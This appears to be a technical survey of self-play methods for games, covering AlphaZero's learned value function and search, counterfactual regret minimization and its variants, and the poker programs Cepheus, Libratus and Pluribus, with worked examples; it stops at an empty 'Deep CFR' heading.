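# Self-play and learned value functions in poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

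## Learning by self-play with a value function, and the conditions it relies on

In self-play training, a program repeatedly plays both sides of a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts it based on the results. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaZero started with random moves in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, learned without human games, and beat a leading program in each. Poker, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and the board game Diplomacy each lack something that AlphaZero's method relied on, so the teams that built agents for them had to change the method, sometimes substantially.

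*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes a design with two parts. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good a board position is. Alan Turing proposed this pairing in a 1952 paper, and the chess machine Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In chess programs of that kind, human experts chose the features used in the evaluation, whereas AlphaZero learned its evaluation from games against itself. The self-play value recipe combines training through self-play, a learned evaluation, and a search that uses that evaluation.

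### The basic terms, in a game with four stones

Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so this is a two-player zero-sum game.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always take one" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin every time". A value function gives the expected final result from a given situation. For a game this small anyone can write it out, from the point of view of the player about to move and assuming good play on both sides:

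- one or two stones left: +1, because the player takes them all;
- three stones left: −1, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two;
- four stones left: +1, because the player takes one and leaves three.

Search means choosing a move by examining possible continuations. A player who has the list above needs little search. With four stones on the table, the player can see by looking one move ahead that taking one stone leaves the opponent in a −1 position. Without the list, the player has to follow every line to the end of the game. This is easy with four stones but impossible in practice in Go, where the full tree has about 361^300 branches, as roughly estimated by Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt DeepMind's Go program and explained it in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang*.

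A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. Suppose the opponent always takes one stone. A player facing three stones would lose against perfect play, but can beat this opponent by taking one stone, letting the opponent take one, and then taking the last. The best response beats "always take one" whether it moves first or second.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the stone game, two players who both follow the value list are in equilibrium. The first player takes one stone and wins, and the second player cannot do better by changing policy. The game has more than one such equilibrium because a player with three stones left has two moves, both losing, and can choose either.

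### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a method built around a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position s, the network returns a policy p, which is a list of move probabilities, and a number v, which estimates the final result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). The parameters are random at the start, so neither output is useful yet.

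Before each move the program runs a tree search, with 800 simulations per search in training. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one path through the tree of possible continuations. At each step it favours moves that have scored well on average in earlier simulations, that the network rates as probable, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the path, and the program averages that value into the record of every move along it. By the end of the search, the simulations have tried some first moves much more often than others. The program converts these counts into proportions, which form a new policy π, and picks its move from π. It then uses the same network to search and move for the other side, and the two sides alternate until the game ends and the rules determine the result z.

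Every position in the finished game is now a training example. The learning algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where the squared term pulls the value towards the actual result, the middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small.

For example, suppose the network gave a position v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The squared term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training will push v up. Suppose also that the network gave three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visited them 600, 150 and 50 times, so π is 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The middle term is then about 0.85. Its minimum for this π is about 0.70, which it would reach if the network's probabilities equalled π.

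The network improves by learning to copy the search, which usually picks better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. The improved network then guides the next search toward more useful positions. This also eases a problem that is severe in other kinds of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). Go has no score along the way, so, as Jang puts it, nobody knows whether a move was good until the game is over. A learner with only the final result must work out which of a few hundred moves deserved the credit. AlphaZero's search supplies a target for the policy at every move, as Dwarkesh points out when introducing the interview.

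Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the final results in the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million, so part of AlphaZero's strength evidently came from which positions the network directed it to search.

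### Why self-play is safe between two opposed players

A program that trains only against itself might learn to beat its own habits and nothing else. For two-player zero-sum games, mathematics going back to John von Neumann's work of 1928 explains why such a program can also do well against strangers. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and that in a balanced game a player who follows an equilibrium policy does not lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does.

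Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected score when the first player uses policy x and the second uses y. The second player's expected score is −u(x, y). Let x\* and y\* be in equilibrium, with w = u(x\*, y\*). The second player cannot gain by leaving y\*, so u(x\*, y) is at least w for every y, which means x\* guarantees the first player at least w against any opponent. By the same reasoning, u(x, y\*) is at most w for every x, so y\* guarantees the second player at least −w. A player who takes each seat half the time and plays the equilibrium policy in both therefore averages at least (w − w)/2 = 0.

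In the stone game, w is +1. The equilibrium player wins every game from the first seat and may lose every game from the second, so it at least breaks even when it plays both seats equally often.

Games of this kind have another convenient property: any equilibrium policy can be paired with any other. Suppose x′ and y′ form a second equilibrium with score w′. Because x′ secures w′, y\* concedes no more than w, x\* secures w, and y′ concedes no more than w′,

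w′ ≤ u(x′, y\*) ≤ w ≤ u(x\*, y′) ≤ w′

and all of these numbers must be equal. So it makes no difference which equilibrium a training run happens to find. Two programs trained on different continents, each at its own equilibrium, can sit down opposite each other and neither has a reason to regret its choice.

The guarantee is only against losing, so an equilibrium policy may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In the stone game, a player facing three stones may take two, which is an equilibrium move but gives up the win against an opponent who always takes one. The guarantee also covers a trained program only to the extent that training has brought it close to an equilibrium. Plain self-play can fail to do this. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it may cycle, with version A beating B, B beating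 C and C beating A.

### What the recipe takes for granted

Chess, shogi and Go share five features that the recipe uses, and it is worth seeing where each one enters.

Both players and the network see the whole position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game of this type, every position has a single, well-defined value, which v can approximate. A poker position has no such value, because the worth of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards.

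The simulator is exact and fast. AlphaZero had what Silver and colleagues call "perfect knowledge of the game rules", and the search used it to generate each new position, recognise the end of a game and score it. Speed mattered because the 2017 chess run played 44 million games. At roughly 80 moves a game and 800 simulations a move, that is close to three trillion simulations, which was feasible because 800 of them took about 40 milliseconds. By contrast, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran their training games at about half real time, which works out at fewer than four decisions a second in any one game.

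The method also relies on games being fairly short. The value output learns only from the final result, which depends a good deal on any one move in a game of 80 moves but very little in a game of 20,000. The list of possible moves must also be manageable, because AlphaZero's network gives a probability to every one. Its encoding of chess has 4,672 moves, most of them illegal in any given position.

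The method also needs two opposing sides, because both halves of the safety argument depend on one side's loss being the other's gain. With more players, if each computes an equilibrium separately and plays their part of it, their combined strategies may not be an equilibrium, as Facebook AI points out in its account of the six-player poker program Pluribus.

The last condition is that nobody disputes the result, which is harder to program than it looks. Human Go players finish by agreeing that the game is over and which stones are dead, and if they disagree they play on. A computer needs a mechanical rule, so Go programs train under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which can count a group as alive when any experienced player would consider it dead. Jang mentions that his own code recently had a bug in such a position. The remedy is to play everything out, which makes games longer. Jang gives 250 to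 300 moves, while Berner and colleagues take 150 as usual for Go. AlphaZero's developers also had to choose a rule, and scored any chess or shogi game that ran past a maximum length as a draw.

### Four games that break the conditions

In poker, players bet on cards that the others cannot see. StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands up to hundreds of units in real time. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and issue their orders at the same time. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the source for the Diplomacy figures below and the upper limit for poker. The StarCraft II figures come from Vinyals and colleagues, and those for Dota 2, chess and Go come from Berner and colleagues.

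| Game | Players | What is hidden | Decisions per game | Choices per decision | Main condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | Nothing | About 80 | About 35 | None |
| Go | 2 | Nothing | About 150 | About 250 | None |
| Poker | 2, or 6 | Other players' cards | A few per hand | At most thousands | Visible information; with 6 players, also two sides |
| StarCraft II | 2 | Enemy units out of sight of one's own | Thousands | About 10^26 | Visible information; short games |
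| Dota 2 | 2 teams of 5 | The map away from one's own units and buildings | About 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | Short games; visible information |
| Diplomacy | 7 | The orders others are about to give | One set of orders per turn | Often over 10^20 | Two opposed sides |

The columns measure slightly different things in each row. A "choice" in StarCraft II includes what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. In Diplomacy, a choice is a complete set of orders. A player may have 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, which gives 26^17, or about 10^24, possible sets. The Dota 2 count is for a single hero. Even so, the gaps between chess and the video games are too wide for a different way of counting to close.

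A Dota 2 match has ten heroes but only two sides. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that each team is equivalent to one player because teammates share everything they see. Diplomacy is literally zero-sum, since its scores always add up to the same total, but it has seven players, so two can cooperate and both gain at the expense of a third. The guarantee for two-player games therefore does not apply.

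All four games still have a result that a computer can score and software that plays by the exact rules, though that software may be slow. The conditions that fail differ from game to game, and so do the fixes. Anyone applying the method to a new setting therefore has to work out what can replace each missing condition and what that replacement requires. Often it requires human knowledge. Bakhtin and colleagues observed in 2021 that earlier work on StarCraft and Diplomacy had started from records of human games, and that the Dota 2 team had relied on rewards designed by people who knew the game. AlphaZero needed neither human games nor hand-designed rewards. A method that starts from human games works only where people have already played a great many of them, and hand-designed rewards are only as good as their designers' understanding of what leads to winning.

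## Hidden information: finding a strategy with counterfactual regret minimization

AlphaZero's kind of search fails even in a game small enough to work out by hand. Brown and colleagues use a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the winner gains two points and the loser loses two if either player chooses Scissors; otherwise, a win is worth one point. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice, so it is as if both chose at once. Player 1's scores are as follows.

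| Player 1's choice | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

In equilibrium both players choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Going down each column confirms that this policy scores zero against every reply:

- against Rock: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0
- against Paper: 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0
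- against Scissors: 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Now suppose player 1 looks one move ahead, as a chess program would, and gives each resulting position its equilibrium value, which is zero for all three. The 40/40/20 mix then scores no better than playing Rock every time, but an opponent who knows that player 1 always plays Rock will answer with Paper and win every game.

Rock is worth zero only while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium mix. If player 1 shifts to 50% Rock, 40% Paper and 10% Scissors, the opponent's best reply is to play Paper every time. Rock then loses a point whenever player 1 plays it, and player 1 loses an average of 0.3 points a game. The value of an action therefore depends on how often the player chooses it, which never happens in the stone game. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) introduced this example in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*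 and attributed the mistake to treating the opponent's policy as fixed when the opponent can adapt.

### Regret matching

One way to find the right mix is to play many rounds and record what each action would have scored. An action's regret in one round is the score it would have had minus the score the player's policy actually had. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, adds up each action's regrets over all rounds so far. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

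Suppose player 1 starts with Rock and the opponent plays Paper, so player 1 scores −1. In the second round the opponent plays Rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: score against Paper | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Regret, compared with −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy for round 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Round 2: score against Rock | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Regret, compared with −1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
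| Total regret | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Policy for round 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The policy used in round 2 has an expected score of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−2) = −1.25. Scissors would have been the best choice in round 1 but was the worst in round 2, so its probability drops from ¾ to ⅓.

Whatever the opponent does, regret matching guarantees an average regret of at most Δ√|A|/√T after T rounds, where Δ is the range of possible scores and |A| is the number of actions. Here scores run from −2 to +2 and there are three actions, so the bound is about 6.93/√T. After 10,000 rounds, playing the same action every time would have earned at most 0.07 points per round more than the player's policies did.

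### Why the average policy is the one to keep

To compute an equilibrium, both players run regret matching against each other. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of their policies over all rounds, u(x, y) player 1's expected score, and g the average score over the run. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, then

max over x of u(x, ȳ) ≤ g + ε

min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ g − ε

The first line holds because a fixed policy scores the same against ȳ as it scores on average against all the policies that went into ȳ. The second line is the same statement for player 2, whose score is the negative of player 1's. Subtracting the two shows that the most player 1 can get against ȳ is within 2ε of the score x̄ guarantees, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average policy. The subtraction works only because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the argument does not apply to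 general-sum games, where the players' interests partly coincide.

The argument doesn't apply to the policies in use at the end of the run, which can cycle indefinitely. If one player leans towards Rock, the opponent's regret for not playing Paper rises. The opponent then moves to Paper, which raises the first player's regret for not playing Scissors, and so on. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) tested a variant called Regret Matching+ on another game with three actions per player and only one equilibrium. After 100,000 rounds, the gains each player could make by switching to a best response still totalled on the order of 0.1 points.

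### From one decision to a whole game

Poker players make a sequence of decisions, often without knowing exactly which situation they are in. An information set is a group of situations that look identical to the player who has to act. In poker, it contains every deal consistent with the player's own cards, the public cards and the bets so far. A policy must use the same action probabilities in every situation in the set.

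One could in principle run regret matching on a list of every complete plan for the game, but even toy games have far too many plans to list. Leduc hold'em, a practice game with six cards and only 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017).

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) avoids the list by running regret matching separately at every information set. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. This form of CFR shares only self-play with AlphaZero's three-part recipe. It has no learned value function, and it doesn't need to estimate what a position partway through the game is worth because its calculations run to the end.

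Kuhn poker, another practice game, is played with a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and a bet is one more chip. Suppose player 1 holds the Queen and has passed, and player 2 has bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if player 2 has the Jack and loses two if player 2 has the King. Player 1 cannot tell these two situations apart, so they form one information set.

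Suppose player 2's current policy in this spot is to bet every King and half the Jacks. Each of the two deals has a probability of 1/6, so the Jack gets a weight of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and the King a weight of 1/6, which makes the King twice as likely. Calling is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−2) = −2/3, compared with −1 for folding. If player 1's current policy is to call half the time, that policy is worth −5/6, so the regret is +1/6 for calling and −1/6 for folding. CFR multiplies these regrets by the total weight of the information set, 1/4, and adds the results, +1/24 and −1/24, to the running totals. If these are the first entries, player 1 will always call here in the next round, which will make betting the Jack less attractive to player 2. If player 2 bet only a third of the Jacks, calling and folding would both be worth −1.

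The weights include the probabilities of the deal and of the opponent's actions, but not the probability that player 1 passed in the first place. The values are called counterfactual because they are calculated as though player 1 had been trying to reach this point. If the weights included player 1's own choices, an information set that player 1 currently avoids would have a weight of zero. Its totals would never change, so the program could not improve its play there, even if better play would make the information set worth reaching.

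One iteration of CFR goes through the game in this way and updates every total. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets, so reducing those regrets reduces the overall regret. The proof assumes that players never forget their own earlier actions.

When CFR averages the policies from all iterations, it weights each policy at a given decision by the probability that the player's own actions lead there. Suppose that in one iteration player 1 passes with a Queen 10% of the time and then always folds to a bet, and that in another player 1 passes 90% of the time and then always calls. Someone who tossed a coin before each game to choose between these policies would face a bet after passing nine times as often with the second policy, and so would call 90% of the time. The weighted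 average also calls 90% of the time, while an unweighted average would call only half the time.

For player i, the average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × |Iᵢ| × √|A| / √T

where |Iᵢ| is the number of information sets at which player i acts and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Four times as many iterations halve the bound, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth.

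In large games, CFR's general bound can be too loose to be useful. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR on a simplified form of two-player limit hold'em, the variant of poker with fixed bet sizes. They sorted hands of similar strength into ten groups per betting round, which reduced the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10^14 to about 57 million. After two billion iterations, the general bound was still roughly a thousand times the entire range of payoffs. Yet the measured exploitability of their policy, meaning how much more a best-responding opponent can win against it than against equilibrium play, was only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand in the simplified game. They also derived a tighter bound for poker, but in a new setting it is better to measure exploitability, where possible, than to rely on the general bound.

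### Three ways to speed it up

The original CFR visits the whole game in every iteration and weights all iterations equally. Later versions changed one or both of these properties.

Sampling reduces the computation in each iteration but adds noise, so more iterations are needed. Zinkevich and colleagues drew one random deal per iteration, so the program visited only 18,496 of the roughly 1.65 trillion states in the simplified game. A single processor core could run about 750 iterations a second. After 200 million iterations, which took less than two days on four processors, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and exploitability was below 0.013 of a small bet per hand. In 2009 Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended the idea into a family of methods called Monte Carlo CFR. In the most popular of these, the program samples the cards and the opponent's actions but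 examines every action of the player whose regrets it is updating.

CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets every negative regret total to zero after each iteration. In ordinary CFR, an action whose total has fallen to −50 needs more than 50 iterations with a regret of +1 before the player will try it again, whereas in CFR+ one such iteration is enough. CFR+ also weights each iteration in the average policy in proportion to its number, so later iterations count more. Brown and Sandholm (2018) report in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* that CFR+ is in many cases at least ten times faster than CFR, although its best known bound is worse by a factor of two. These two changes do not improve Monte Carlo CFR, which uses sampling.

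Linear CFR, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in the same paper, also weights the regrets, so that iteration t counts t times as much as the first. They explain why with a choice between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration all three are equally likely and the player's expected score is about −333,333, so the first two actions both look excellent, with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. The first action's total regret then falls slowly, initially by only about half a point per iteration. CFR and CFR+ both need 471,407 iterations before the player always chooses the best action, but Linear CFR needs only 970. The weights of those 970 iterations add up to about 471,000, so together they correct the regrets about as much as 471,407 equally weighted iterations.

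Such extreme mistakes are possible in no-limit poker, where a player can risk \$20,000 to win a pot of \$500. Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on four late stages of no-limit hands, and Linear CFR did particularly well in the two with small pots. It did poorly in Goofspiel, a small card game that probably has no comparable mistakes, and over very long runs it seemed to fall behind CFR+. Discounted CFR is a compromise that reduces old positive regrets more slowly than Linear CFR does and halves negative ones at every iteration. It matched or beat CFR+ in every game they tried, usually by a factor of two or three.

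The choice of version therefore depends mostly on whether the program can feasibly visit the whole game in each iteration. If it can, CFR+ and Discounted CFR are the strong candidates. If it has to sample, CFR+ loses its advantage, but linear weighting still helps. Brown and Sandholm found that giving early regrets less weight also improved Monte Carlo CFR, again most clearly where large mistakes were possible.

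### The near-solution of limit hold'em

In January 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin announced in *Science* that they had "essentially" solved heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player game that Zinkevich and colleagues had simplified. They merged only hands that differ by a swap of suits, instead of grouping hands as the earlier work had. This left 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, about 360 times as many as in the largest simplified version solved before.

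Storage was the first obstacle. CFR stores the total regret and the accumulated policy for every action at every information set, which came to 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them about thirteenfold. Without the accumulated policy, which they later discarded, the data took up 10.9 terabytes of disk space. They divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread them across 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration of CFR+ took about an hour, and the full run of 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

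The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. One mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined somebody playing the best counter-strategy against Cepheus without error, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Because of luck, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime is still uncertain by about 0.64 mbb. At 95% confidence, the player could not tell an exploitability of 1 mbb from an exact solution. "Essentially" here means that the remaining error is too small for a human to detect in a lifetime of play.

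The run also proved the common belief that the dealer has the advantage. With best play on both sides, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand. As dealer, Cepheus opens by calling only 0.06% of the time, in line with conventional advice. When it is not the dealer, it plays a wider range of hands than most human players. Other equilibrium strategies may differ, so these choices may not be the only correct ones.

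### Signs of failure

The most likely mistake with CFR is to use the policy from the last iteration when the guarantee covers only the average policy. Bowling and colleagues did publish the last policy for Cepheus, however, having noticed that the last policy's exploitability regularly falls towards zero in CFR+. They also computed an average policy but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The choice was sound because they could calculate the exploitability of both policies in the full game. No theorem had guaranteed that the last policy would be good, and the updating rule that CFR+ uses does not converge in the three-action game of Cai and colleagues. If the exploitability of the current policy levels off or jumps around while that of the average keeps falling, the run is working and the average is the policy to use.

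Averaging is harder when a neural network represents the policy, since it may not be possible to average the outputs of many networks from different stages of training. Partly for this reason, researchers have looked for versions of regret matching whose last policy can be used without averaging. Cai and colleagues proved that two smoothed variants have this property in games where each side makes a single choice, and that they approach equilibrium quickly with occasional restarts. Their proofs do not extend to games with a sequence of decisions. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) covers some sequential games, including those with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, but it guarantees only that some policy during the run will be close to equilibrium, not necessarily the last.

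The other failure is easier to predict, because anyone can estimate the size of the tables before starting. For limit hold'em, the tables had to cover 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, with about 2.4 actions each and eight bytes per action. Compression made that just about manageable. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, is too large even to go through once without sampling. Grouping similar situations makes the tables smaller, but coarser groups can weaken play. When Zinkevich and colleagues played their programs against each other in the full game, the one with ten groups per round beat the one with five by 0.02 of a small bet per hand. A program with low exploitability in the simplified game can still have large weaknesses in the full game, where an opponent can exploit any difference between hands that the program treats as identical. The no-limit programs Libratus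 and Pluribus still rely on grouping but do further calculations during play, while Deep CFR replaces the tables with neural networks. A value function can also replace the later part of the game, as long as its input includes the probabilities of each player's hidden cards.

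## Poker agents built on regret minimization: Libratus, Pluribus and Deep CFR

In the version of two-player no-limit hold'em that researchers use, each player starts a hand with \$20,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars. This version has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for CFR's tables. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, describes how their program Libratus dealt with this. Before play, Libratus used CFR to solve a much smaller approximation of the game. During play, it worked out more detailed solutions for the situations that came up.

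### Abstraction and the blueprint

An abstraction is a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. For bets, this means allowing only certain sizes. The best reply to a \$101 bet is nearly the same as to a \$100 bet, so ignoring the difference does little harm. Brown and Sandholm chose most of Libratus's bet sizes, which were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, by looking at what earlier programs had bet.

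Card abstraction puts similar hands into the same bucket. Libratus used no card abstraction in the first two of the four betting rounds. It grouped the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million buckets, about 22 to a bucket, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million buckets, about 1,900 to a bucket. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush might share a bucket, although the difference between them can decide a hand at the highest level of play.

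Brown and Sandholm ran Monte Carlo CFR on this abstraction. The resulting policy, which they call the blueprint, covers the entire game but is detailed only in the early rounds. They sped up the calculation about threefold by usually skipping actions whose regret was already very negative. To save memory, the abstraction leaves out some information about earlier cards, so CFR's convergence proof, which assumes perfect recall, does not strictly apply.

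The blueprint alone was no better than existing programs. It lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leader, by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. When Libratus also did calculations during play, it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28.

### Why solving a subgame on its own is unsafe

A subgame is everything that can still happen after a given sequence of bets and public cards, for every combination of private hands. By the third betting round, the subgame is small enough to solve during play without grouping any cards, but the program still has to assume something about the opponent's hand. Earlier programs calculated the probability of each hand by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe because the opponent can switch to a different policy.

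The modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game from the previous section shows the problem. Player 1 chooses in secret, and player 2's reply is the subgame. If player 1's blueprint is the equilibrium mix, every reply scores zero on average. A solver that relies on the blueprint may therefore settle on "always Rock", which player 1 can beat every time by switching to Paper.

Safe subgame solving adds an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent can play the subgame or take a fixed payoff equal to that hand's estimated value under the blueprint. If the new policy let any hand earn more than its fixed payoff, the opponent would play the subgame with that hand. The solver therefore has to find a policy that works against every hand, not just against the expected mix of hands.

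In the example, player 1's "hand" is the secret choice, and all three payments are zero. Let player 2 choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s. To keep player 1 from scoring more than zero with any choice, player 2 needs:

- against Rock: −p + 2s ≤ 0
- against Paper: r − 2s ≤ 0
- against Scissors: −2r + 2p ≤ 0

Together these give p ≤ r ≤ 2s ≤ p, so r = p = 2s. The only solution is 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, which is the equilibrium.

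In poker the alternative payoffs are only estimates. Brown and Sandholm proved that if each is wrong by at most Δ, the resulting policy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best policy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. Earlier safe methods used upper bounds on the hands' values instead. This guaranteed a policy no more exploitable than the blueprint, but they played so cautiously that they did worse than unsafe solving in direct matches.

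Libratus also relaxed the constraint for hands the opponent should have folded much earlier, such as a seven and a two. Such a hand can safely earn slightly more as long as reaching the subgame with it is still a mistake.

Brown and Sandholm tested both approaches on smaller poker games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The figures are in mbb per hand.

| Game | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
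|---|---|---|---|
| Small game, two betting rounds | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large game, two betting rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Game with three betting rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving gave the best result in the first game but was almost ten times worse than no solving in the second. Safe solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of four every time. Libratus used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the third betting round, because unsafe solving often works well and needs less advance calculation. After that, it used safe solving.

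### Libratus's three modules and the 2017 match

The first module computed the blueprint, which Libratus normally followed in the first two betting rounds. The second solved subgames and handled bets that the abstraction left out. If the abstraction contains bets of \$100 and \$200 and the opponent bets \$150, rounding to either size can lead to a poor reply. Libratus instead solved a new subgame that included the actual bet, and repeated this after every further bet outside the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In a small test game, exploitability was 1,465 mbb per hand with rounding and 119 with nested subgame solving.

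Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the first two rounds, which left gaps that opponents could look for. The third module, the self-improver, filled some of these gaps overnight. It picked three first-round bet sizes that the opponents had used often and were far from those in the abstraction, and computed replies to them. The professionals' attempts to find weaknesses thus determined which parts of the blueprint it extended. Libratus mostly did not try to exploit the professionals' mistakes, because doing so would have made its own play easier to exploit.

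In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, who split \$200,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and finished ahead of each of the four. Brown and Sandholm estimated the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002. Their estimate treats the hands as independent, which is only approximately right because both sides adapted during the match. By comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two strongest programs by 12 and 24 mbb per hand.

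### Pluribus and the six-player game

With six players, CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and playing an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee against losing. Brown and Sandholm (2019) therefore aimed only for their six-player program, Pluribus, to beat strong human players consistently. CFR still guarantees that a player does about as well on average over training as with the best single fixed policy, and it eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

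Libratus solved each subgame to the end of the hand, which takes too much computation with six players. Pluribus stops its search partway, so it needs values for the leaves, the positions where it stops. Giving each leaf a single fixed value would cause the same problem as looking one move ahead in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. If the searching player bets only with very strong hands, the opponents can choose the version that folds more. The bets then win little, so the search moves towards a more balanced policy. (DeepStack, the subject of the next section, makes the value of a leaf depend on the probabilities of the hidden hands.) Pluribus also works out a policy for every hand it could hold before choosing an action for its actual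 hand.

Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about \$144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pluribus played on two processors with less than 128 GB of memory and averaged 20 seconds a hand against copies of itself.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, using a statistical technique to remove some of the luck from the results. In the first, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. It won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies. The copies won an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. They could not deliberately collude against the human because they did not know their opponents' identities or adapt to them.

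Both results are statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but the margins are uncertain. A two-sided 95% interval for the first result runs from about −1 to 97 mbb per hand. The result against Ferguson alone is not statistically significant.

Six-player hold'em may also suit methods designed for two players unusually well. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out that most hands soon come down to two players. Success at this game is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work in games where many players stay involved until the end.

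### Deep CFR: networks in place of tables

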